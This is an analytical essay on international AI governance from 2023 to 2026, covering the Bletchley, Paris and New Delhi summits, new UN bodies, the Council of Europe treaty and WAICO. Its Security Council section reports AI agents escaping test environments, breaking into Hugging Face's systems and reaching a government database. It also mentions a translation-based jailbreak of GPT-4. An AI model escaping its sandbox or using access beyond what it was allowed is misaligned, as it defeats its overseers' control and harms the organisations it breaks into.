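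Fear of an anticipated danger was probably the main reason governments first met. They had no cheap remedy available, and a year before the summit most ministers had given frontier AI little thought. Fear explains later events less well. If it had remained the main motive, cooperation should have deepened as evidence of risk accumulated between 2024 and early 2026. Instead, the United States abandoned the report and the network dropped "safety" from its name. The American position changed with the president, as it did on climate change. Beck warned that such a moment lasts only as long as public attention does, which fits these years, but it also means that the institutions have to continue without the fear that created them.

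| Product | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | signed | signed |
| Seoul leaders' and ministers' texts, 2024 | signed both | signed neither |
| Network of institutes, since 2024 | member | not a member |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | took part | took part |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | did not back it | took part |

The United States and China, the two main producers of the hazard, both attended the Bletchley summit, but the first edition of the International AI Safety Report is the only later summit product they have shared. Companies are similarly divided. American firms wrote most of the published safety frameworks, while DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's strongest developers, were not among the twenty signatories of the Seoul commitments. An American developer that wants to loosen its risk thresholds can therefore point to Chinese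 competitors that have never published any.

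## The AI summits in Paris and New Delhi

The ministers at Seoul had left the next host the task of helping them agree on shared risk thresholds. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for new institutions, called the summits a natural venue for that work. France held the next one, the AI Action Summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-host. It widened the agenda beyond safety, which had been the whole reason for meeting at Bletchley Park, and divided the preparations into five subjects: public goods, the labour market, culture, global governance, and trust, safety and security.

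*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026), a memo written before the Paris AI Action Summit, warned that the focus of the series could drift as other forums competed for political attention. The hosts later changed the focus deliberately, and competition had little to do with it.

### What governments signed in Paris

Participants came from more than 100 countries, and the summit produced a Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. This statement is separate from the Paris Declaration on AI safety of November 2026. Its signatories set out six priorities: accessible AI, so that poorer countries do not fall further behind; AI that is open, ethical, safe and trustworthy; innovation without a concentrated market; good jobs; systems that are sustainable "for people and the planet"; and closer coordination between governments (Prime Minister of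 Canada, 2025).

Most of the initiatives launched at the summits concern access, energy and work. Founding members set up a platform for public-interest AI, starting with about 400 million dollars, to support open data, training and shared computing. The International Energy Agency is to track AI's electricity use, and a network of observatories will study its effects on jobs.

The signatories covered the dangers of AI in one short paragraph. They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted their voluntary commitments, and promised to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity", which roughly means the spread of false or manipulated information. They named no other risk, not even biological weapons or loss of human control, which had alarmed many of the same governments fifteen months earlier. They also left out the thresholds from Seoul. Ignorance cannot explain these omissions,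 since the first full International AI Safety Report had come out less than two weeks before.

The Canadian copy of the Paris summit statement lists 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission as signatories. Climate Action gives a later count of 61 countries and the same two organisations. China, India, Japan and Germany signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused.

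### Two refusals

The United States declined to give its reasons for not signing, according to the Law Gazette. The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign ‘inclusive’ AI declaration at summit* mentions reports that American officials had objected to the wording, which included references to "sustainable and inclusive AI". Vice-President JD Vance's speech at the summit is better evidence. In The Spectator's transcript, he says he has come to talk about AI opportunity instead of AI safety. He also warned that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and that countries which bought cheap technology from authoritarian states were chaining themselves to a master. DW reports that he left after speaking and so missed President Emmanuel Macron's reply that AI needed rules if people were to trust it, though Macron also wanted to cut red tape.

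Explaining Britain's refusal to sign in a letter to a member of the House of Lords, the minister Baroness Twycross (2025) wrote that the government agreed with much of the statement, but that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. Britain did sign agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit, and Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* that it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with.

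The two governments gave nearly opposite reasons for refusing to sign. Britain said the statement did too little about security, while the United States apparently thought governments were already worrying too much. Britain's explanation is plausible for February 2025, when it was about to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The explanation looks weaker given what Britain signed a year later.

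### Investment and rivalry

Separately from the statement, Macron announced 109 billion euros of investment in French AI on the eve of the summit, and on its second day Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said Europe would mobilise 200 billion, Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. According to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025), 20 billion of the 200 billion is for "gigafactories", computing centres large enough to develop the most complex models. Private investors had promised most of each sum, so it is hard to tell how much of the spending the summit caused.

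Macron called the French plan France's equivalent of Stargate, the 500-billion-dollar data-centre project that OpenAI and its partners had announced in January. That same month, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower price. European governments could reasonably conclude that they were falling behind the United States and China.

Vincent Ginis, a Belgian academic, wrote in the newspaper De Standaard that the talk in Paris had moved from shared risks to who gets AI, who controls it and who stays ahead. He thinks the risks cannot be managed nationally, but that governments feel less need to cooperate as they come to treat AI companies as national assets. This is a difficulty for Beck even if nobody is being cynical. Governments could ban CFCs and keep refrigerators, because the hazard was a by-product of something people wanted.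 With frontier AI, the capabilities that alarm governments are largely the same ones that investors pay for. If a model can do the work of a skilled programmer, including a skilled hacker, a finance minister has reason to both fear it and want one.

### New Delhi: a pillar for everything

India's AI Impact Summit opened in New Delhi on 16 February 2026. It was the first summit in the series to be held in the global South and by far the largest. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) puts attendance at 300,000 and describes the event as more of a trade show than a policy conference. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* counts representatives of more than 100 countries, but quotes a participant who found Chinese participation "almost nonexistent", as the dates overlapped with the Chinese New Year.

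The declaration appeared late on Saturday 21 February, a day after most people had expected it, Fortune (2026) reports. In the official text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), the endorsers arrange their aims under seven "chakras", or pillars, and attach at least one initiative to each:

| Pillar | Initiative |
|---|---|
| Sharing AI resources | A charter on affordable access to basic AI resources |
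| Growth and social good | A collection of successful uses that other countries can copy |
| Secure and trusted AI | A shared library of tools, benchmarks and good practice |
| Science | A network of research institutions |
| Social empowerment | A platform for exchanging experience |
| Human capital | Principles for retraining workers and a playbook on workforce development |
| Resilience and efficiency | Principles and a playbook on efficient systems and infrastructure |

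The endorsers "take note of" or "recognize" these initiatives but do not promise to adopt any of them. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times. The endorsers set no deadlines and commit no money, so a country that wanted cheaper access to computing power gained a charter on the subject but no funding.

Companies also promised, in what were called frontier AI commitments, to share data on how people use AI and to help test whether systems work in different languages and cultures. They can choose their own tools and methods for this testing, according to the Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. Perrigo (2026) observes in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* that the commitments did not overtly mention the earlier summits' work on risk. At Seoul, companies had promised to halt a model if they could not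 keep its risks below a threshold.

Money was again plentiful outside the declaration. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, claimed more than 250 billion dollars in infrastructure commitments, according to NewsX.

The delegates did hear about danger. Sam Altman of OpenAI told them that early forms of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, and warned of a global totalitarian regime. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought that AI might match human abilities in general within five years. Yoshua Bengio presented the second International AI Safety Report. But its preface shows how far the language had shifted. In it, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, recommends a shared understanding of AI because it will "build trust, enable adoption" and help to spread prosperity. The declaration contains no reference to the report. In Beck's terms, well-placed people were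 still staging risk, but the declaration that governments endorsed did not reflect it.

### Ninety countries

Early press reports gave 88 supporters, and IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) raised the number to 91 after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined. A Chinese post from June, 天天值得买's *《AI影响峰会宣言》签署* (2026), still gives 91 and lists the names. The ministry's own list now also includes Colombia, bringing the total to 92: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The countries include the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Ukraine, Iran and Israel.

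Of these 90 countries, 39 were not on the original list from the Paris AI Action Summit. They include the United States, Britain and Russia, but about thirty are developing countries, from Bhutan to Tanzania. Nigeria, South Africa and the African Union Commission signed in Paris but are not on the New Delhi list.

### Three texts on danger

Set side by side, the passages on safety shrink from one summit to the next.

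| | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Paris AI Action Summit statement, 2025 | New Delhi declaration, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | "serious, even catastrophic, harm", including loss of control | "risks of AI to information integrity" | none named; "potential security aspects" |
| Reason to act | many risks are "inherently international in nature" | benefits depend on "advancing Trust and Safety" | security helps in "building trust and maximizing societal and economic benefits" |
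| Companies | "particularly strong responsibility" for safety | voluntary commitments noted | "industry-led voluntary measures" |
| Next step | joint science, national policies, another summit | continued work on information risks and transparency | better understanding of security, a voluntary library of tools |
| Countries | 28 | 58 (later 61) | 90 |

The New Delhi declaration does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". Brookings argues that safety still played a part, and cites the endorsers' remark that "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI is the foundation of trust. This reading is generous, because a system can be secure, meaning that outsiders cannot easily break into or corrupt it, and still do great harm to the people it is used on.

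More governments have signed as the texts have contained less about danger. This only partly resembles the trade-off in climate diplomacy between broad membership and strict duties, because none of the three texts imposes a duty, so the milder ones did not spare governments any obligations. The totals are also hard to compare because Britain invited only a small group to Bletchley Park, where every country signed even though that text contained the most about danger.

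The United States signed a warning of catastrophe in 2023, refused to sign a mild statement in 2025 after a change of president, and signed in New Delhi in 2026 after the text had changed. The New Delhi text leaves out safety and risk, as well as the words "governance", "regulation", "inclusive" and "sustainable". American officials had reportedly objected to the last two. The text also adds a promise to respect national sovereignty.

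In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, the American delegate told the other governments in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI", and complained that too many international forums kept up an atmosphere of fear (Kratsios, 2026). Brookings suggests that the American signature may nevertheless show some openness to voluntary cooperation. That is possible, but the text contains no global governance, so the United States could endorse it without giving anything up.

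Britain's decision to sign in New Delhi is harder to explain. It refused to sign in Paris in 2025 because the statement was unclear about global governance and weak on national security, and the New Delhi declaration covers neither. If those were its real reasons, they applied more strongly the second time. Britain may have wanted to support India, or have decided that such declarations don't matter much. Still, it made the same choice as the United States both times.

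### Access as the more pressing risk

Another explanation for the change of subject is more favorable to the governments concerned. Most countries do not build frontier models, and many can hardly afford to use them. On this view, they widened the agenda because being left out is the danger they actually face. In remarks published by the United Nations, Secretary-General António Guterres said that most developing nations find themselves "left out in the cold" and warned of a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots". Brookings likewise traces the shift to much of the world's wish to take part in AI and its fear of being shut out by cost, regulation, or systems that do not fit its needs.

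This explains much of what governments added. A developing country would be expected to ask for affordable connectivity, training and local languages, and the large number of new signatories in New Delhi suggests that many found the subject worth signing up to. But it does not explain what governments took out. France, a rich country, presided over the first big cut to the passages on danger. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, used his speech as co-host in Paris to call for "governance and standards" to manage risks, as The Wire reports, which was more than the American vice-president would accept.

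Some officials from poorer countries also saw safety as their own concern. At a session in New Delhi recorded in Digital Watch's *From Technical Safety to Societal Impact* (2026), Lourino Chemane, who leads Mozambique's national AI strategy, defined safety as "the protection of people, not only systems". He wanted human oversight, protection for women and children, and a say for affected communities. Mozambique had already adopted rules for data centres and cloud computing, and was revising its cybersecurity strategy because of problems with AI. Jibu Elias, an Indian researcher on the same panel, objected that AI systems do not cover the languages of tribal peoples and that data centres use up groundwater where it is scarce.

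Language shows how closely the two concerns can be connected. In 2023 researchers at Brown University found that GPT-4 would often answer a dangerous request that it refused in English if the request was translated into Zulu or Scots Gaelic. Testing models in neglected languages therefore serves the people who speak them and helps protect everyone else. At the New Delhi session, Sara Hooker, co-founder of Adaption Labs, proposed that developers report which languages their models cover and what they have not tested. Such a commitment could be checked, unlike anything in the declaration.

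Kratsios argued that the two aims conflict, because a focus on safety and "speculative risks" protects established companies and isolates developing countries from the AI economy. His point about established companies has some force, but he was also promoting American exports. He advised countries to achieve "sovereignty" by buying the best available technology, which he said was American, and announced export finance and a corps of volunteers to help install it. A policy of more exports and fewer rules suits the United States, the leading producer of the hazard, whether or not it helps countries like Mozambique.

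New subjects probably entered the texts because poorer countries wanted access to AI, while older subjects such as safety were probably dropped because of American opposition and the general race for investment. Governments have not published their drafts, so this explanation relies on who wanted what and the order of events. Adding access did not require dropping safety, since the statement from the Paris AI Action Summit included access and at least some safety.

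Older treaties deliberately offered countries with less technology access to it in return for restraint. Under the Montreal Protocol, rich countries paid for new coolants and poor countries accepted limits on the old ones. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promises civil nuclear technology to countries that renounce nuclear weapons. The AI summits have offered neither funded access nor limits.

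### One community of fate?

Beck thought that people who recognise a global risk come to see themselves as a community of fate, because the same thing could happen to all of them. The delegates in New Delhi were concerned about two different risks. A model that helped someone release a virus would threaten Maputo as much as San Francisco, whereas exclusion from AI would threaten only Maputo, and San Francisco might profit from it.

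Exclusion is not a global risk by Beck's definition, because it affects particular places, economists can estimate it, and money can largely make up for it. It belongs to the older conflict over wealth. Beck argued in his 1986 book that societies leave this conflict behind only once they have reduced real material need, and many of the countries at the New Delhi summit have not reached that point. His early theory therefore predicts fairly well that they would ask for access first, while his later theory does not.

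A defender could answer that the community exists whether or not its members notice, just as people who have never thought about rising seas still share them with islanders. This answer supports the descriptive thesis that the community exists, but it doesn't support the prediction.

Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Perrigo that AI development is so concentrated in the United States, with a little in China, that nothing forces a global conversation: "You don't really need much of the rest of the world". He is right about building the models, but American companies may still need the rest of the world as customers. Kratsios boasted that more than three quarters of the billion people who use the leading American AI platforms live outside the United States. Their governments could ask for test results or incident reports as a condition of market entry, much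 as European courts used access to data to change American surveillance rules. No group of governments proposed this in the declaration.

### What the signatures are worth

By the five marks, cooperation weakened with each summit. The signatories in Paris jointly acknowledged one minor part of the danger, and those in New Delhi acknowledged none. The shared scientific assessment continued alongside the summits but shaped neither text. Governments made no checkable promises about risk and adopted no binding rules. Governments and companies invested heavily, but they did so to get more AI, so the investments do not count as the costly change in conduct Beck had in mind.

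These agreements came from the prestige of the hosts, the habit of ending a summit with a text, and perhaps fear of missing out, rather than from danger. Russia and Ukraine, as well as Israel and Iran, signed the same New Delhi text on AI although it contained no common threat, so a long list of signatories is poor evidence that a threat has brought countries together.

Of the producers, China signed both the Paris and New Delhi texts, while the United States signed only the New Delhi one. That text is the first since Bletchley Park that both countries have signed, and it commits them to the least.

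The next summit will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities, prosperity for all and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use", which at least returns the word "safe" to the programme. Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, is helping to shape the summit as the government's delegate. Switzerland also wants to make developing countries' participation a theme, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The United Arab Emirates, which is investing heavily in AI data centres, will host the following summit in 2028, according to Swissinfo (2026).

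## AI at the United Nations and in new international bodies

The AI summits have no staff, budget or permanent members, and each host can change the subject, as France did. An institution is harder to redirect because its mandate and meetings outlast the mood in which governments created it. Beck expected the cosmopolitan moment to pass when public attention did, but any institutions that grew out of the alarm of 2023 could keep working after it faded. Since 2024, governments have founded a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue at the United Nations, opened a human rights treaty for signature in Europe, and signed an agreement to create a new organisation in Shanghai.

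### Two resolutions and a compact

The UN General Assembly, in which each of the 193 member states has one vote, adopted its first resolution devoted to AI in March 2024. The United States drafted it, and more than 120 countries co-sponsored it. In July the Assembly adopted a second resolution, drafted by China, on helping developing countries build up their own AI. The United States supported it, although China could cite its call for a "non-discriminatory" business environment against American limits on chip exports. Both resolutions passed without a vote, so each rival had accepted the other's text within four months. This committed them to little, because Assembly resolutions of this kind are only recommendations.

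The General Assembly can, however, create bodies and give them work. In September 2024 it adopted the Global Digital Compact, which covers only civilian AI. In the compact, governments agreed to set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue about how to govern it. Russia tried at the last minute to amend the larger pact that includes the compact, but the Assembly voted 143 to 7 not to consider the amendment.

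The United States was still leading this work at that time. In December 2024, in *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, the British diplomat James Kariuki thanked the US secretary of state for American leadership and cited the first AI resolution. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council nine months later that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". He repeated the point in New Delhi.

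### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

The Assembly set up both bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality. The UN Innovation Network's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* describes the panel's mandate as "strictly scientific, non-political". Members assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI and publish a summary every year. They may not tell governments what to do, and military AI is outside their remit.

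The secretary-general chose the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 applicants, and the General Assembly appointed them as a group in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. China, Russia and most American allies voted in favour, while the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's powers. Under the previous president, the United States had accepted the compact in which states promised to create the panel.

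The panel's members elected Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs and published a *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) on 1 July, ahead of a full report in 2027. According to the United Nations, they warn that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. They cover seven subjects, including the economy, human rights and child safety, a much wider range than in the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs. "We can no longer say we did not know," António Guterres said at the launch (Global Issues, *‘The science is here’*, 2026).

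Like the IPCC, the panel reviews existing research rather than doing its own, and informs policy without prescribing it. But its 40 members report every year and, unlike the IPCC, can publish without government approval. This suits a technology that changes by the month. The members had published a brief on a July incident by the time the General Assembly opened in September. The drawback, as with the International AI Safety Report, is that governments can disown the findings more easily. The IPCC's first report also fed into treaty negotiations that began within months, whereas the AI panel has no such negotiations to inform.

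The panel reports to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in full in Geneva on 6 July 2026, five days after the preliminary report came out. Governments, companies and researchers use the dialogue to compare approaches. They cannot adopt rules there, and each meeting produces a summary by its two co-chairs. The next meeting is due in New York in 2027. Its co-chairs are then supposed to consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities, which will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact. This is the only point in the process at which governments are meant to agree on anything, and any agreement will not be binding.

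### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

The Security Council is the only UN body that can give orders to every state. Five of its fifteen members, the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France, are permanent and each have a veto. It had discussed AI several times since July 2023, but its meeting of 23 September 2026 was the first to focus on the safety of increasingly capable systems, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*.

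Unlike the meeting at Bletchley Park, this one followed real incidents. In July, AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks without supervision, escaped their test environments during an internal evaluation at OpenAI. They broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached outside systems during similar tests. On the day the Council met, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

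France invited Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face to speak, so the Council heard from both the company whose agents had broken in and the company those agents had attacked. BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that Bengio told the members they faced a threat "that none can contain alone". He added that none of them would have chosen it. Beck had made both points about global risks.

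Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports the speakers' requests, which were more specific than anything in the summit declarations. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring what models can do, and for secure channels through which governments and technical experts could share new threats. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to check whether others were keeping their commitments. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face suggested requiring companies to share full records of what their agents do.

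All four wanted some system for reporting or disclosing incidents. Like the duty to warn that followed Chernobyl, such a system is among the easiest measures for rivals to accept.

The executives' pleas may be sincere and still serve their companies, just as international limits on CFCs suited DuPont. Bengio was unconvinced by the companies' argument that competition leaves them no choice. "They've told us they would slow down if they could," he said. "They can." Delangue objected to the staging, warning that science-fiction imagery frightens people and should not drive decisions. He thought the greater risk was that only a few companies and countries would have powerful AI.

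The permanent members disagreed about whether the Council should discuss the subject. Xinhua's Chinese-language report summarises all five speeches, and the Russian legal news agency RAPSI gives a fuller account of Russia's.

| Permanent member | Position on 23 September 2026 | Where it wants governments to act |
|---|---|---|
| France | AI should not develop faster than people can understand and control it | Shared rules under the UN |
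| Britain | Governments must ensure safety and openness by companies | Global standards, through its G20 presidency in 2027 |
| United States | Fast progress is no reason to pause or to create new global governance | Partnerships with allies |
| China | Development and security matter equally, and countries should choose their technology freely | The UN as main channel, and the new body in Shanghai |
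| Russia | Each state decides how to keep AI under human control | Specialised UN forums that work by consensus |

British foreign secretary Ed Miliband agreed with the companies that preventing disaster could not be left to them, according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). At the same meeting, Kratsios warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Two days later, in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) contrasted President Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" even with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

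Russia's deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, objected to the Security Council as the forum, arguing that Western states dominate it, that Africa, Asia and Latin America have too few seats, and that other UN bodies already deal with cyberattacks and autonomous weapons. The point about representation is fair, though Russia also has an interest in forums where a single objection can stop a decision. Repkin's example of such a body was a group of government experts in Geneva, which had agreed on a report about autonomous weapons earlier that month. The report includes a working definition of these weapons and ways to keep them under human control. This is progress after years of argument, but the report is not a treaty, and Guterres had asked governments to conclude one by 2026. In November he told the Council that "killer robots must have no place in our future", according to Global Issues'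 *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

France had called the September meeting as a briefing, so the Council had no text to vote on. It could do more if its permanent members wanted it to. In April 2004, after the discovery of a Pakistani network selling nuclear technology, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to pass laws keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other private groups. The resolution bound all UN members at once, without each having to ratify a treaty. Amodei's proposed ban on using AI for biological weapons would fit that model, at least for private groups. But the American position would probably have to change first, and no permanent member is likely to vote for limits on its own government's AI.

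AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's annual debate that week, up from five speeches four years earlier. The Center on International Cooperation saw governments acting at three scales at once: some in groups that already agreed with each other, Washington and Beijing in a limited arrangement for AI incidents, and all of them through the new UN bodies. The Call for Control, published the same week, also bypassed the Security Council's vetoes.

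### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe, the human rights organisation whose court ruled against Switzerland on climate change, is separate from the European Union and has 46 member states. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, is the first treaty designed to place legal duties on states over how people use AI. Eleven states outside the organisation took part in the negotiations, including the United States, Canada and Japan. China did not take part, and the organisation had expelled Russia in 2022.

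States that join the treaty must make sure that AI, from design to retirement, is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess and reduce the risks of AI systems, and consider banning uses that no safeguard can make acceptable. People whose rights an AI system seriously affects must be able to get enough information to challenge the decision and must have somewhere to complain. Members report to one another on how they apply the treaty, but there are no inspectors or penalties.

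These duties apply to public authorities and to companies working for them. For the rest of the private sector, which builds nearly all frontier AI, each state may apply the same duties or choose "other appropriate measures". The United States had pressed for even more freedom to exempt companies.

The treaty does not cover national defence. States also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still comply with international law. The treaty also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights. This exemption matters more for frontier AI than the negotiators may have realised. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face that summer were in an internal test, so it is debatable whether the treaty covered the incident.

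The United States, Britain, Israel, the European Union and several smaller European states signed the treaty on the first day. Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine followed in 2025. Signing alone does not bind a state to the treaty's duties. The treaty takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. At the end of 2025, too few had ratified it for it to be in force. By comparison, the convention on reporting nuclear accidents took effect a month after governments adopted it.

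The American administration rejects global governance and is unlikely to ratify the treaty, which its predecessor signed. Most of the states likely to join already have, or are preparing, laws that do much of what the treaty requires, so it may change little for them even though it is binding. It could matter more in countries with weaker laws, whose citizens would gain a standard to cite in court.

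### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Chinese premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI organisation at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, or WAICO. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists China, Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos among the founders. WAICO will be an independent body of governments with its headquarters in Shanghai.

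The founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization want AI to be "beneficial, safe and fair", and their agreement commits the organisation to the purposes of the UN Charter. According to China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry said in 2025 that the aim was to narrow the gap in access to AI and answer the hopes of the global South. The agreement is a treaty, as Stan (2026) notes in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, but a treaty can oblige states to support an organisation without requiring them to restrict AI models. Neither article mentions any power to inspect laboratories, test models or set binding limits.

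Even so, the organisation offers poorer countries a permanent place to ask for technology and training, which the summits did not. A government like Mozambique's, which got only voluntary charters in New Delhi, might reasonably want to join whether or not it shares China's politics. China gains influence over standards and probably customers for its companies.

The United States did not sign. It had responded to such plans three weeks before the ceremony, when Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity at a summit of Pax Silica, the American-led partnership on AI supply chains. He said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). Instead of a global framework, he offered "innovation sovereignty" through partnerships among free-market economies. At the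 Security Council in September, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, condemned exclusive "small circles" that force countries to take sides, and invited more states to join WAICO, which Xinhua's account of his speech describes as an open platform. Both powers thus present joining their own group as a free choice and treat the rival group as a form of control.

### More cooperation, or rival camps

These bodies overlap a good deal, which some scholars would see as an advantage. The political scientists Robert Keohane and David Victor argued in 2011 that climate policy could work well with a loose set of institutions rather than a single comprehensive one, because states could move ahead where they agreed and adapt as they learned. AI governance might benefit in the same way. The panel can supply evidence, the European treaty can protect rights, and WAICO can spread access, and a country can take part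 in all three. The bodies also show some signs of connection. Guterres attended the signing in Shanghai, China voted for the UN panel, and Bengio's two scientific reports can draw on each other.

Daniel Drezner, another political scientist, has argued that overlapping institutions mainly help the powerful. A large state can use whichever body suits it and ignore the others, while a small state struggles to send delegates to all the meetings. The American record fits this argument well. Since January 2025 the United States has rejected or opposed one UN body after another while building up its own partnership. China praises the UN as the main channel and has also founded an organisation headquartered in China. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the two countries as moving further apart.

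One test of the two readings is whether any of these bodies could require its most powerful member to do something it would otherwise refuse. WAICO has no known power to do this to China, and Pax Silica is unlikely to be used against the United States. If China and the United States both belonged to one organisation with weak rules, they could at least strengthen the rules later, as governments did with ozone after 1985. Two organisations that each lack one of the main producers do not provide that starting point. At the Security Council, the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared AI to the atom, but AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which the United States and the Soviet Union both joined in 1957, in the middle of the Cold War.

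The view that rival powers are building separate camps is therefore more convincing for WAICO and Pax Silica than for the UN panel, whose work neither power controls. WAICO may turn out better than its origins suggest if it attracts members from both sides, but with 29 founders it is too early to tell.

AI has led to new institutions, but they are strongest where they require the least. The UN panel adds a second shared scientific assessment alongside the International AI Safety Report. The European treaty would set binding rules once in force, but it excludes defence and lets governments decide how to treat companies. None of these institutions has yet produced a verifiable commitment to limit a dangerous system, or a change in conduct that required a sacrifice.

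Danger only partly explains why governments came together on AI. The Council of Europe began exploring a treaty in 2019 out of concern for rights, when hardly any government worried about frontier AI. The Global Digital Compact responded to both fear of AI and demand for access to it, and China presents WAICO mostly as an answer to that demand. The Security Council meeting is the clearest case in which alarm, and then actual incidents, brought governments together, but it is also the one that ended without a decision.

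China and the United States are both in the Security Council and the General Assembly, but no new institution has the support of both governments. The scientific panel comes closest because it has American and Chinese members, but they serve as individuals, and neither government has to accept their findings.

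## The Call for Control and the Paris Declaration of 2026

The leaders who brought loss of control back into AI diplomacy came mostly from countries that build none of the strongest models. Governments had not mentioned it in their joint statements at the Paris AI Action Summit or in New Delhi. On 21 September 2026, two days before the Security Council meeting on AI, Norway and Finland published a short appeal with leaders from 18 other countries and the European Commission. Seven weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron got a smaller group of governments and several leading AI companies to sign a longer declaration in Paris.

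### The three demands in the Call for Control

The appeal, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), is about 240 words long. The leaders insist that people must keep AI under their direction and control, and make one demand each of companies, governments and UN members.

Companies should test their models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. The companies at Seoul had volunteered to do some of this, but the leaders want the testing to be mandatory.

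The declaration calls on governments and regional organisations to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region can draw on scientific expertise and trusted testing. The last measure responds to a complaint that poorer countries made in New Delhi that others were leaving them out. Kenya and South Africa were among the first to sign.

The leaders' most far-reaching demand is that UN members explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The ministers at Seoul never produced the shared thresholds they had planned, so the institution would first have to get governments to agree on some. It would also need to learn when a model had crossed one. At first only the developer would know, so convening states would be of little use without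 verification. The leaders did not specify what the states would do once convened.

Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026) report in *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, published in the Wall Street Journal, that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has proposed a "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. The G20 created that board in April 2009, five months after Beck's Harvard lecture on the crash. The board was not created by a treaty and cannot punish anyone, but the United States and China both belong to it, and its members review how far each has carried out the agreed standards. An AI body on this model would be weaker than the International Atomic Energy Agency but much easier to set up.

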